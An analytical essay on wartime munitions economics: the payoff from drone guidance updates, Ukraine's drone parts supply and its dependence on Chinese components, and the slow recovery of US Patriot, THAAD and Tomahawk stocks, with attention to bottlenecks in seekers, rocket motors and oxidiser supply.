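The total gain from new guidance depends on how many drones use it before the enemy finds a counter. Suppose the share of launched drones with the new guidance rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over R months, and the enemy fully counters it after T months. If T is no longer than R:

extra hits = launches per month × gain in success rate × T² ÷ 2R

If every drone gets the guidance at once, the last part of the formula becomes simply T. For an army that launches 300,000 drones a month and raises their success rate from 0.15 to 0.75, this gives:

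| Time to reach all drones | Extra hits if the lead lasts 3 months | Extra hits if it lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| At once, by software update | 540,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 6 months | 135,000 | 540,000 |
| 12 months | 67,500 | 270,000 |

With a three-month lead, the army gains eight times as much from updating its drones instantly as from fitting them with modules over a year. Even a brief lead can therefore help an army whose drones already have onboard computers. If it still has to build the modules, the enemy may counter the guidance before most drones have it.

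Counters usually arrive gradually and rarely remove the whole gain. If a counter needs hardware, the enemy also has to manufacture it, so the new guidance software stays effective for longer. However, a small combat trial may give the enemy an early sample to study. An army could avoid this by waiting until it has enough drones for a large first attack, but it would then lack the combat footage that developers use to improve the software, and its drones would age in storage.

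### Redesign times

Once the enemy has countered a drone's hardware, how quickly its maker can respond depends on where the parts come from. Artur Savchii, an analyst at the Kyiv think tank Serpens Center, told the Associated Press that Ukrainian makers can redesign domestic drones and components within days, but that changes can take months to pass through foreign supply chains (ABC News, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal*, 2026). This is one analyst's judgement, and redesigning a radio board is much easier than developing a jet engine. But even a rough difference between days and months matters when the enemy adapts within a few months.

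If the enemy needs T days to counter each new design, the redesign takes D days, and the old stock takes S days to use up, then:

share of time with an uncountered design = T ÷ (T + D + S)

This assumes that the depot issues its oldest drones first. For an enemy that needs 90 days:

| Stock in storage | Redesign takes 5 days | Redesign takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 30 days | 72% | 50% |
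| 300 days | 23% | 20% |

A fast redesign hardly helps when the existing stock is very large, because troops spend most of the cycle using up drones that the enemy already knows how to stop.

### Stored weapons

Weapons can become obsolete without physically decaying. When Russian jamming made Excalibur shells less accurate, those in storage lost value along with those at the front. An FPV drone left over from 2023 would now have to fly on frequencies that Russian jammers have covered for years.

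Other weapons lose only part of their value. Interceptor drones built in the spring of 2026 are mostly too slow for jet Shaheds. But Russia still launches propeller-driven Shaheds, and Ukraine shoots down 95 to 100 percent of those, depending on the weather. A large stock can also be useful at a low success rate. If enemy countermeasures cut the rate to 5 percent, 500,000 old drones would score 25,000 hits, as many as 50,000 new drones at 50 percent. But the old drones would need ten times as many flights, and therefore far more crew time.

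An army can reduce the risk of its stored drones becoming obsolete by stockpiling the parts that change slowly and adding the rest later. A new enemy jammer doesn't make a frame, a motor or an explosive charge useless. Radios, cameras and autonomy modules are more likely to need replacing, so workshops could fit them shortly before use. This only works if the army can get enough of these parts at short notice, and it still needs some complete drones for the first weeks of a war.

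Of the weapons used in the air war over Ukraine, the air-to-air missiles on Ukraine's fighters have stayed useful the longest. They cost far more than interceptor drones, but engineers designed them to catch fast aircraft, so they were already fast enough for a threat that appeared in large numbers only this summer. The problem is that Ukraine doesn't have enough of them.

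## The parts in a small drone and who makes them

Assembling an FPV drone takes little skill, so a shortage of one component can cap output long before a shortage of workshops does. If a factory has enough workers and money, then:

drones per month = smallest value of (parts available ÷ parts needed per drone)

Suppose a factory can get 100,000 frames, 90,000 batteries and 320,000 motors a month. Each drone needs four motors, so the factory can build only 80,000 drones. More frames or batteries wouldn't increase output, because motors are the limiting part.

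The most detailed public account of Ukraine's parts supply is *Building the Arsenal*, published in September 2025 by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, with the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, a trade association. It draws on a poll of 30 manufacturers, 13 longer interviews and customs records, and it separates the parts that Ukraine makes from those it only assembles. The sample is small, since Ukraine had more than 500 drone makers by 2024, and both organisations want allies to invest in Ukrainian factories.

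### From the frame to the explosive

The frame is the easiest part to make. Workshops cut it from sheets of carbon fibre, and 16 of the 30 manufacturers made their own frames or hulls. They import the carbon fibre because Ukraine does not produce it industrially.

Motors are harder to produce in Ukraine. Each one has a ring of small permanent magnets that spins around copper coils. The magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal that makes them very strong for their weight. Eight of the 30 manufacturers bought motors from Ukrainian suppliers, but the magnets inside still came from abroad, mostly from China. Since 2023, Ukraine has charged companies no customs duty or value added tax on imported finished drone parts, but the Snake Island Institute found that they still paid tax on magnets and other materials. A complete Chinese motor could therefore be cheaper than one assembled in Ukraine.

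Ten million drones with four motors each need 40 million motors a year. Each motor contains a dozen or more magnets, which brings the total to roughly half a billion magnets. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker TAF, once tried to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month. Russian buyers bought the factory before he could close the deal. It could have supplied motors for about 25,000 drones a month, and Ukraine would need about 33 factories of that size to build ten million drones a year.

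Ukrainian companies assemble battery packs themselves but have to import the lithium cells. Carmakers and toolmakers buy similar cells, so the world makes far more of them than drones could use. The risk for Ukraine is losing access to Chinese cells or having to pay much more for them.

The flight controller is a small circuit board that reads the drone's motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor many times a second. Ukrainian workshops can make the board and load their own software onto it, but Ukraine makes none of the tiny components they solder to it. Only two of the 30 manufacturers bought flight controllers from Ukrainian suppliers. Chinese companies make drone electronics on a far larger scale and at roughly half the cost, according to the Associated Press.

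Half of the manufacturers in the survey bought their communication systems in Ukraine, a larger share than for any other part. This may be because crews change frequencies so often that a nearby supplier is valuable. The chips in those radios still come from abroad. Fibre-optic drones also need a spool of glass fibre, and Ukraine doesn't make the fibre. Serhiy Honcharov, who runs an association of Ukrainian weapons makers, told RBC-Ukraine in June 2026 that fibre was the scarcest drone part. Its world price has multiplied because armies and data centres want it.

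Ukraine also doesn't make some types of explosive, so drone makers depend on imports and don't control the price. A shortage of explosive is particularly hard to work around. Better aim can make up for a slightly smaller charge, but a drone with no charge can only observe.

Few makers publish a breakdown of a drone's cost by part. At the prices given earlier, an autonomy module makes up between an eighth and a quarter of the price of a $400 drone. A thermal camera can cost more than all the other parts combined. The Snake Island Institute reports that the price of a high-end infrared module in the American market rose from $400–500 to more than $1,500.

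Customs data probably understate Ukraine's imports of drone parts. Ukraine recorded $135 million of imported drone components in 2024, almost eight times as much as in 2023. That is about $62 for each of the 2.2 million drones it built that year, which seems too little to cover the foreign motors, magnets, cells and electronics in a drone that costs several hundred dollars. Many parts probably enter under other customs headings.

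### Counting Ukraine's drones

Reports on Ukrainian drone production mix four kinds of figures. Capacity is the number of drones factories could make with full orders and enough parts, contracts are the number ordered, and deliveries are the number that have reached the army. Official claims and targets, the fourth kind, may refer to any of these three.

Interfax-Ukraine (2025) reported a count for the early years by StateWatch, an analysis centre that combined the records of defence agencies and companies. The count is too low because it leaves out drones ordered by charities, military units and cities. The Snake Island Institute's estimate for 2022 is somewhat higher. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives yearly totals from 2023 onwards and the Defence Ministry's plan for 2026. The delivery figure for 2025 comes from a minister's statement in The Kyiv Independent's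 *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025), and the capacity figure comes from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). President Zelensky's claim and target appear in Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*.

| Period | Drones | What the number measures | Source |
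|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | Output, partial count | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | Output, estimate | Snake Island Institute |
| 2023 | 800,000 | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | Output, partial count | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPV drones delivered | The Kyiv Independent |
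| January 2026 | Over 8 million a year | FPV capacity | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| 2026 | 7 million | Ministry's plan | Euromaidan Press |
| July 2026 | 10 million a year | President's claim | Struck-Feshchenko |
| No date given | 20 million a year | Target, with foreign support | Struck-Feshchenko |

The figure of ten million drones has referred to different things. In September 2025, the Snake Island Institute gave it as the industry's reported capacity. In June 2026, Zelensky planned to produce that many during the year, according to bigmir)net's *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026). By July, he was describing it as current output.

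Deliveries offer a rough check. The Defence Ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports an October 2026 announcement that the agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many. The increase is therefore about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline, and it refers to deliveries rather than production. If it applied equally to FPV drones and held for the whole year, the agency would receive about 8.9 million of them in 2026. Charities and military units also buy drones, so a total near ten million is plausible. But some of the agency's growth may come from orders that units used to place themselves.

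The ministry's count of verified hits provides another check. At ten million drones a year, Ukraine builds about 833,000 a month, and the ministry counted 257,264 hits in October, or 31 for every 100 drones built. In January it counted about 105,800. If output was then still at the 2025 average of about 333,000 a month, the rate was 32 hits per 100, and the whole increase in hits came from building more drones. If output had already reached 500,000, the rate was only 21, and better guidance or crews may have contributed a good deal to the increase. These rates also include reconnaissance drones, which don't strike targets, and reusable bombers, which can each make many hits.

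Money used to be the main limit. Ukrainian arms makers ran at only 37 percent of their capacity in 2024, according to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy*. Foreign governments have since paid for much more, and in February they pledged a record $38 billion for 2026. Orders have also grown faster than deliveries this year. That may only reflect the delay between order and delivery, but it could also mean that parts or factories are starting to limit output. If so, more money alone won't bring output to 20 million.

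### Long-range drones and Russian output

Ukraine makes far fewer long-range drones. On August 28, Zelensky set a goal of 1,000 a day for strikes on Russia and said the average was 300, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) from the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi. Militarnyi treats both numbers as production, though Zelensky's words could also mean launches. Production and launches may be close, since in April the French analyst Clément Molin estimated from official statements that Ukraine was launching 237 a day. At 300 a day, Ukraine would make about 110,000 long-range drones a year, or roughly one for every 90 drones of all kinds, based on Zelensky's figures.

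Launches are the best guide to Russia's output of long-range drones. Russia launched a record 6,583 in April, or 219 a day, including decoys. Over many months, launches can't exceed production by much unless Russia is running down a stockpile, so its factories probably make at least about that many.

The evidence on Russia's production of small drones is weaker. Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in September 2025 that Ukraine needed to produce 400,000 unmanned systems a month to compete with Russia. If he meant that Ukraine had to match Russian output, Russia was making about 4.8 million a year. This fits Bendett's estimate that Russia used perhaps as many as 4 million in 2024, but a minister asking for a bigger budget has a reason to choose a high number. On these figures, Ukraine's claimed output in 2026 is about twice what Russia made in 2025, though growth in Russian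 production since then could have closed much of that gap.

### Chinese export controls

In 2022 Ukraine imported about 530,000 drones, 97 percent of them from China, and made only a few thousand. Many of the imports were camera drones from DJI, the world's largest drone maker. DJI stopped selling directly to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but volunteers kept buying its Mavic 3 through dealers. The price rose only from about $2,600 to $2,900.

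The Chinese government then restricted exports in steps, according to the Snake Island Institute. In June 2023 it banned sales of long-range drones above 7 kilograms to both countries. From September 2023 it required licences to export drone engines, infrared cameras and some radio equipment, and in December it added some lidar, which measures distance with a laser. The controls of September 2024 affected small drones most, because they covered flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, and limited shipments by parcel post.

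Parts kept arriving, but more slowly. Twelve of the 30 manufacturers in the survey reported delays in deliveries from China, and seven reported trouble with customs and shipping. Oleksii Babenko, the founder of Vyriy, said buying through a third country added only 1 or 2 percent to the price and that the delay was the bigger problem. Other reports describe much larger price increases. Some components tripled in price in early 2024, when Chinese flight controllers became very hard to get, and by mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking at least twice as much for many items. Both accounts could be true if the indirect route adds little to the price but suppliers charge heavily for the risk of breaking the rules.

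Russia is formally subject to the same controls, but the Snake Island Institute reports that Chinese companies exported at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. Russian companies have also bought Chinese production lines and moved them to Russia. Vyriy once benefited from this, when a Chinese motor factory told Babenko that he could now order almost without waiting because its big Russian customer had become self-sufficient.

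Ukrainian and Russian companies often buy from the same Chinese factories, and RBC-Ukraine reports that managers schedule visits so that the two groups don't meet. One manufacturer told the Snake Island Institute that large Russian orders had pushed Ukrainian buyers down the queue. Experts told the Associated Press that Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because sanctions close other markets to it. But Russia doesn't have to worry that China will favour Ukraine. Zelensky thinks China already leans slightly towards Russia, and he said that even a slight lean matters a lot because of China's size.

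### How much still comes from China

In early 2024, China directly supplied almost 90 percent of the drone parts that Ukraine imported, according to customs data cited by the Associated Press. The share fell to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025 and 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026.

China's true share is higher, because many parts customs officers record as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories, though nobody knows how many. If half of the other 72 percent were Chinese, China would supply 64 percent of the imports. The figures also exclude Chinese materials inside other countries' products, such as the magnets in a European motor.

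Company records suggest a real but smaller change. Three years ago Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China, and it now makes or buys 70 to 80 percent of them in Ukraine. Other manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that China supplies up to 40 percent of theirs. But a manufacturer can still depend on China for a small share of its components. If only one of a drone's ten kinds of part comes from China, losing it stops production until the maker finds another supplier. *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* (Fulco, October 2026) similarly concludes that Ukraine has cut its dependence drastically, but that the parts it still buys are hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

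Yakovenko told the Associated Press that a complete switch to Western parts could make drones up to 60 percent more expensive and reduce output by about as much. This is one manufacturer's upper estimate. With a fixed budget, a 60 percent rise in cost would reduce the number of drones by only 37.5 percent. If production fell by 60 percent, much of the loss would come from parts that Western suppliers couldn't deliver at any price.

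To score as many hits with 40 percent of the drones, an army would have to multiply its success rate by 2.5, for example from 15 to 37.5 percent. On the CSIS figures, terminal guidance could raise ordinary crews' success rate that much, but an army already above 40 percent couldn't improve that much because its new rate would have to exceed 100 percent. The guidance modules would also need chips and cameras from non-Chinese suppliers.

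European governments have accepted that Ukraine can't stop using Chinese drone parts yet. In August 2026, CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* said that Ukraine had reportedly obtained an exemption from the European Union to buy Chinese drone components. Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, describes it as a waiver of the EU's procurement rules. The EU pays for a growing share of Ukraine's weapons and sent another €1.2 billion on October 7. A strict rule against Chinese parts would have kept some of that money from being spent on drones that Ukraine could build. The waiver avoids this but weakens the incentive to pay more for European parts, and European factories need buyers who will pay more before they can expand.

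### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so a pilot can find a soldier or a warm engine in the dark or through smoke. Its sensor, a microbolometer, is a grid of tiny elements whose electrical resistance changes as infrared radiation warms them. A chip measures these changes and turns them into a picture. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so makers often use lenses of germanium, a metal-like element that lets it through.

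Ukrainian companies design their own thermal cameras but import the sensors and lenses. Chinese lenses are far cheaper than European ones because China has plenty of germanium. Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems, told the Associated Press that Ukraine could make thermal cameras using only European components. But he puts European production at about 600,000 sensors a year and Ukraine's need at 4 million. He said the cameras can't be made without the last 5 percent of Chinese parts.

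Yaroslav Azhnyuk, co-founder of Odd Systems and The Fourth Law, gives lower figures in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies Launch Production of Thermal Imaging Sensors in USA and EU* (2026). He says Europe makes fewer than 500,000 sensors a year and Ukraine uses that many in about five months, or about 1.2 million a year. Taganskyi described need and Azhnyuk described use, so both could be right. If so, Ukraine gets less than a third of the thermal sensors it needs. At ten million drones a year, it has enough for about one drone in eight and needs enough for two in five.

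Azhnyuk says European sensors cost about five times as much as Chinese ones, are often worse, and are almost impossible to buy because European customers need them too. His companies are raising money for a rival factory, so he has an interest in saying this. But the basic complaint is believable, because a Ukrainian camera maker would be foolish to rely on China if it could easily buy elsewhere.

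The planned factories belong to Project Foundation, which The Fourth Law and Odd Systems launched in October 2026. It aims to quadruple European sensor production and double American production within three years, starting in 2027. That would raise European production from 500,000 to about 2 million sensors a year. Even if Ukraine bought all of them, they would meet only half the need Taganskyi describes.

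Other European projects are smaller or slower. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Lynred launches SPIRIT* (2026) describes a €39 million project, led by the French sensor maker Lynred, to develop a fully European supply chain for high-resolution infrared detectors. The project has 15 partners from nine countries and will run for four years from the end of 2026. High-resolution detectors are useful for aircraft and missiles, but Ukraine's immediate problem is a lack of cheap sensors for drones that fly once.

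When a factory runs short of thermal sensors, it builds daylight drones instead, so crews have fewer that work at night. Kyiv has about eight hours of daylight in late December, so a drone without a thermal camera is of limited use for two-thirds of the day. In the identity for total effect, the number of drones stays the same, but the share of the fleet that can do the job falls.

### Replacing a part with software

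Software can replace a sensor, such as a satellite receiver, if the drone can get the same information another way. Ukrainian manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that they have trouble reliably getting some parts, including satellite receivers and inertial sensors, which track a drone's movement. A program can work out the drone's position without a satellite receiver by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images, and jamming doesn't affect this method.

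But this program needs a camera that points at the ground and a computer fast enough to match the images. It works poorly over water or fresh snow, which have few features to match. At night it needs a thermal camera, so a drone maker that replaces a satellite receiver with software may then need a scarcer part. This swap makes sense for a long-range drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most FPV drones don't need the program, because the pilot can navigate using the video feed.

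Terminal guidance can similarly replace glass fibre on many missions, but not when jamming starts before the pilot has marked a target. Where either would work, the choice depends on whether fibre or autonomy modules are scarcer that month.

Software can also replace a small part of a larger component. Thermal sensors drift as their temperature changes, so many thermal cameras have a mechanical shutter that closes briefly and periodically to give the sensor a uniform surface to calibrate against. Vision Systems Design's *LYNRED expands its production to meet the growing demand* describes a camera module that uses image processing instead of a shutter to keep the picture clear. This removes a moving part and avoids interruptions in the video. The module still needs its microbolometer to measure heat, because software cannot recover data that the sensor never collected.

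Nor can software replace a magnet, a battery cell or an explosive charge. It can only reduce how many of them each hit uses up. With the success rates from CSIS's interviews, the saving is large:

| Parts used per hit | Piloted, 15% success | Guided, 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | 26.7 | 5.3 |
| Battery packs | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Explosive charges | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Autonomy modules | 0 | 1.3 |

Guidance saves about 21 motors per hit but adds 1.3 small computers. That is a very good trade for an army short of the magnets that motors need, as long as it can get the computers.

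The Fourth Law and Odd Systems merged in December 2026 mainly because they couldn't produce enough cameras and autonomy systems to meet demand, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026). Their products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers. A company spokeswoman described the current dependence on Chinese components as critical. Better guidance software increases manufacturers' demand for guidance modules, which lengthens the wait for the modules' parts.

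Memory chips are also scarce in 2026, because AI data centres have bought so many that phone and computer makers are short of them. An autonomy module needs memory to hold its program and the camera images it is processing. If Ukraine fitted modules with 2 gigabytes of memory to half of ten million drones a year, it would need 10 million gigabytes, about as much as 1.25 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. The world buys more than a billion phones a year, so drones would hardly affect the shortage. But small customers without long-term contracts are likely to be served last.

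A shortage of modules would matter more than a higher price. If the module's price doubled from $100 to $200 on a drone that costs $300 without it, the module would have to raise the success rate from 15 to 25 percent to cover its cost, and CSIS's interviewees report far more than that. Vision-based navigation for long-range drones would add little to demand for computers. Even 1,000 of these drones a day would need only 365,000 computers a year, while fitting guidance to half of 20 million small drones would take 10 million.

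Software can also make it harder to change suppliers. Manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that replacing even one component often means testing the drone again, adapting its software and adjusting the production line. A recognition model trained on pictures from a Chinese thermal sensor may need new footage before it works well with a European one. Programmers with AI tools could probably adapt the code in days, but someone would still have to test the drone by flying it at night and in the cold.

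## Why missile and interceptor output rises slowly

Makers of large missiles have much less choice of suppliers than drone workshops, which can usually replace a lost motor supplier within months. The PAC-3 MSE, the newest missile for the American Patriot air defence system, contains parts from about 400 companies, and some of the most important parts come from a single factory. In the first 39 days of the 2026 Iran war, American forces fired roughly as many Patriots as that supply chain produces in two years.

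THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk missiles also ran low in the same campaign. THAAD interceptors destroy ballistic missiles at greater heights and distances than Patriots can reach. Tomahawks are long-range cruise missiles that ships and submarines fire at targets on land.

### American stocks before and after

The Pentagon keeps its missile stocks secret, so analysts estimate them from budget documents. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published in April 2026, adds up 20 years of deliveries, takes off 5 percent for training and testing, and subtracts missiles that the United States fired in earlier campaigns or gave to Ukraine. It estimates use in the Iran war from Pentagon statements, Gulf countries' figures and past firing patterns, so that estimate has a wide margin of error.

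CSIS has since revised its figures. *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the April estimates, and Altman (2026), in *Severity Of America’s Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report*, gives those from May. By July the fighting had resumed at a lower rate, and Army Times reported a third set. Two other Washington think tanks also made estimates, JINSA (2026) in July and the Heritage Foundation in August. The Maritime Executive reported the Heritage estimates in *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*.

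| Estimate | Patriot | THAAD | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war (CSIS, April) | 2,330 | 360 | – |
| Before the war (CSIS, May) | 2,500 | 400 | 3,100 |
| Used in 39 days (CSIS, April and May) | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 | Over 1,000 |
| Used in 39 days (JINSA, July) | 1,200 | 200 | 850 |
| Left (CSIS, July) | Under 1,000 | 234–278 | – |
| Left (Heritage, August) | 1,500 | 200 | – |

The July figure for THAAD looks too high compared with the earlier ones. It implies that the stock has fallen by about 150 interceptors since February, but CSIS had already estimated that American crews fired at least 190. New deliveries could explain the difference. In April CSIS expected none before April 2027, but by May the Pentagon's schedules showed missiles arriving throughout 2026. If the United States received eight interceptors a month from March to July, the stock would have risen from 210 to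 250. This explanation requires the number fired to have been close to 190, the bottom of CSIS's range.

For Patriots, CSIS and Heritage differ by more than 500 missiles, so none of these public counts is exact. Both agree that a large part of the stock is gone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) cites reports that President Trump called off a major attack on Iran in July because of an interceptor shortage. In November, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) still described a few stocks as critically short. CSIS has said since April that the United States has enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger is in a later war, above all with China.

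### Fired per day and built per day

According to *Scaling Patriot Production*, from the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, the United States and its partners fired an estimated 225 Patriots a day in the first four days of the war. That was about 132 times the 1.7 a day that Lockheed Martin's factory built.

The ratio is correctly calculated from the 620 interceptors Lockheed delivered in 2025, but it compares the war's most intense days with an average day of production. FPRI also reports that the coalition fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks, or about 49 a day, which lowers the ratio to 29 to 1. If crews fired 900 of those in the first four days, they fired about 26 a day after that. Iran's attacks had fallen sharply by then. CSIS found that after a week, Iran's drone launches were down 83 percent and its ballistic missile launches were down 90 percent.

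Armies fight the opening weeks of a war from stock. No country would build a factory to match the rate of use in the first four days, because it would need the capacity to make 82,000 missiles a year and would then stand almost idle. A more useful measure is how long a year's output would last in combat. At 49 missiles a day, the 620 built in 2025 would last less than two weeks, and the 2,000 a year that Lockheed plans to build would last about six weeks.

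### When the stocks recover

*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Cancian and Park, May 2026) estimates that THAAD stocks would return to their pre-war level by the end of 2029 and Tomahawk stocks by late 2030, while Patriot stocks would take three years or more.

Current output gives a rough check on the Patriot figure. Factories make about 650 interceptors a year, and half go to other countries. At 325 a year, the United States would need 3.3 to 4.4 years to replace the 1,060 to 1,430 it fired. Recent deliveries have been even lower. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that American forces received only 172 Patriots in the 2026 fiscal year.

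Missiles arrive several years after Congress funds them. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile in the 2027 budget, Cancian and Park expect the process to take 53 months: six before the Pentagon signs a contract, 36 more before the first missile arrives, and another 11 before the last one does. In July, Cancian told the BBC that the missiles then arriving were ones Congress had paid for in 2023.

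### The seeker, the motor and the salt

Lockheed assembles the PAC-3 MSE interceptor in Camden, Arkansas. Each missile takes about 24 months from order to completion, according to Defense Express' *How Long Does It Take to Produce One Interceptor Missile*. Lockheed builds the guidance computer, radio link and motion sensors itself, but it depends on other companies for the parts that are hardest to make, so faster assembly alone would achieve little.

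The PAC-3 MSE's seeker is a small radar in the missile's nose. The missile destroys a ballistic missile by colliding with it at a closing speed of several kilometres a second, so the seeker has to be extremely accurate. Boeing makes all the seekers at one plant in Huntsville, Alabama. It delivered about 650 to 700 in 2025, only slightly more than the number of finished missiles. If Lockheed had doubled its assembly lines that year, the supply of seekers would have limited the increase in output to less than 15 percent.

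The solid rocket motor comes from L3Harris, which bought the motor maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2023. FPRI gives its lead time as 30 months, six months longer than for the missile as a whole. Workers mix an oxidiser and a metal powder into a liquid rubber, cast the mixture in the motor case and leave it to cure. They can't speed this up much, because rushing can leave cracks or bubbles that expose extra propellant to the flame and can burst the motor. L3Harris also makes motors for THAAD, Tomahawk and the Navy's Standard missiles. If a war uses up all four kinds of missile at once, L3Harris gets urgent orders for all of them at the same time.

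The oxidiser is ammonium perchlorate, a salt that supplies the oxygen for the burn. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the Pentagon had approved only one American source, the American Pacific Corporation. That was still true in early 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch*. The company has announced a $100 million expansion. Until other producers qualify, a long stoppage at American Pacific would delay almost every large American missile programme, even if the Pentagon had paid for more assembly lines.

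### Why money works slowly

Some of the delay comes from the danger of working with explosives. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, a Tennessee company that mixes explosives, killed 16 people and levelled a building. The company supplied L3Harris's motor business and its two main competitors, Northrop Grumman and Norway's Nammo. Such plants have to work in small batches and keep their buildings far apart, so they can't simply add a night shift and run the mixers faster.

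Testing sometimes takes longer than construction. Andy Davis, a vice-president at Nammo, told Breaking Defense that a propellant has 10 to 12 finely balanced ingredients. If the supplier of one aluminium powder closes, the maker has to reformulate the mixture with another powder, requalify the propellant, and perhaps requalify the motor and the whole missile. Helicon, a small Florida company, wants to become the second source of a rubbery binder used in most solid rocket motors. It expects this to take 18 months to two years after it receives the money.

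Qualification also limits what a country gains from having a missile's design. In July 2026 the US government agreed in principle to license Ukraine to build Patriot missiles. Engineers could send the drawings in an afternoon, but the Polish company WZE took seven years to start producing the tiny motors that push the PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor, sideways.

Missile output also rises slowly because few companies make solid rocket motors. The number of American makers fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017. *Solid Rocket Motors*, a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, cites an estimate that the number of suppliers to the industry fell from 5,000 to 1,000 over two decades. Start-ups such as Anduril and Ursa Major are entering the business, but L3Harris's chief executive, Chris Kubasik, argues that a new motor maker would have to use the same suppliers and wait behind their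 existing customers. Kubasik has an obvious interest in discouraging competitors. Anduril's Bret Perry, who doesn't share that interest, thinks the supply base could support three or four large motor makers, but not every firm now trying to expand.

Money can relieve some shortages quickly. After L3Harris paid for new tooling at a supplier of motor cases, the supplier's monthly output rose elevenfold. Similar help to a nozzle maker raised its capacity four and a half times. Anduril taught one of its nozzle suppliers to make motor cases, because the supplier already had machines that could wind them. Production of metal and composite parts seems much easier to expand than production of chemicals and seekers.

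### Uneven orders

Suppliers are slow to expand partly because the Pentagon has often bought a few missiles one year and asked for hundreds the next. The changes in the 2027 budget are extreme, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*:

| Missile | Requested for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 341 | 3,203 |
| THAAD | 37 | 857 |
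| Tomahawk | 57 | 1,049 |

When a war causes a demand shock like this, the added output comes too late to help in that war. A company that hires welders and buys ovens to make 1,000 missiles a year may also have to lay off the welders when orders fall back to 60.

Gaps in THAAD orders cause gaps in deliveries years later. Breaking Defense's *No THAADs til 2027* (2025) reported that the United States expected to receive no THAAD interceptors between July 2023 and April 2027. The Pentagon later closed part of that gap, apparently by taking missiles ahead of its allies, which increased American stocks but not the world's supply.

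The JASSM cruise missile is the best evidence that steady orders help stocks recover quickly. The US Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, so the factory was already running at full speed when the war began. American aircraft fired more than 1,100 JASSMs, about as many as the number of Tomahawks fired by ships, yet Cancian and Park expect the stock to recover within several months to a year. At $2.6 million each, the JASSM is not a simple weapon. It helped that American forces did not use the missile until 2018, and so had built up more than 4,000.

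The motor makers disagree about whether their factories are the problem. In *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a CSIS study partly funded by missile and motor companies, Rumbaugh and Karako blame several factors, including cycles of demand, complicated supply chains and poorly aligned incentives. Northrop Grumman, which would profit from longer government contracts, says the industry has room to grow if the government signs them, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. The two explanations are reasonably compatible. Short contracts in the past are a good explanation for today's shortage of chemical plants, and those plants would still have to be built after a long contract was signed.

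### From 600 to 2,000 Patriots a year

In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed to raise production of the PAC-3 MSE interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. In July the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion. L3Harris has a seven-year, $4.7 billion contract for the interceptor's motors, and its two new plants in Arkansas should open by 2027 (Giangreco 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*).

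Lockheed's output of Patriot missiles would double about every three years if it grew from 620 in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030, while Ukraine's drone output almost doubled in 2025. If Patriot output rises by the same number each year, Lockheed will build about 7,200 missiles from 2026 to 2030. Foreign buyers are already waiting for more than 4,300, and the Pentagon wants to buy 3,203 with its 2027 budget. That is more than 7,500 missiles, slightly more than Lockheed would make in those five years, and it doesn't include replacements for any missiles fired from now on.

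Seeker production may keep missile output below the plan. The Pentagon signed an agreement in April to triple seeker production, and Defense Express says Boeing needs seven years to do it. If output rises steadily, Boeing would make around 1,500 seekers in 2030, enough for three-quarters of the planned missiles. But seven years may be the length of the agreement, in which case Boeing could reach the target sooner.

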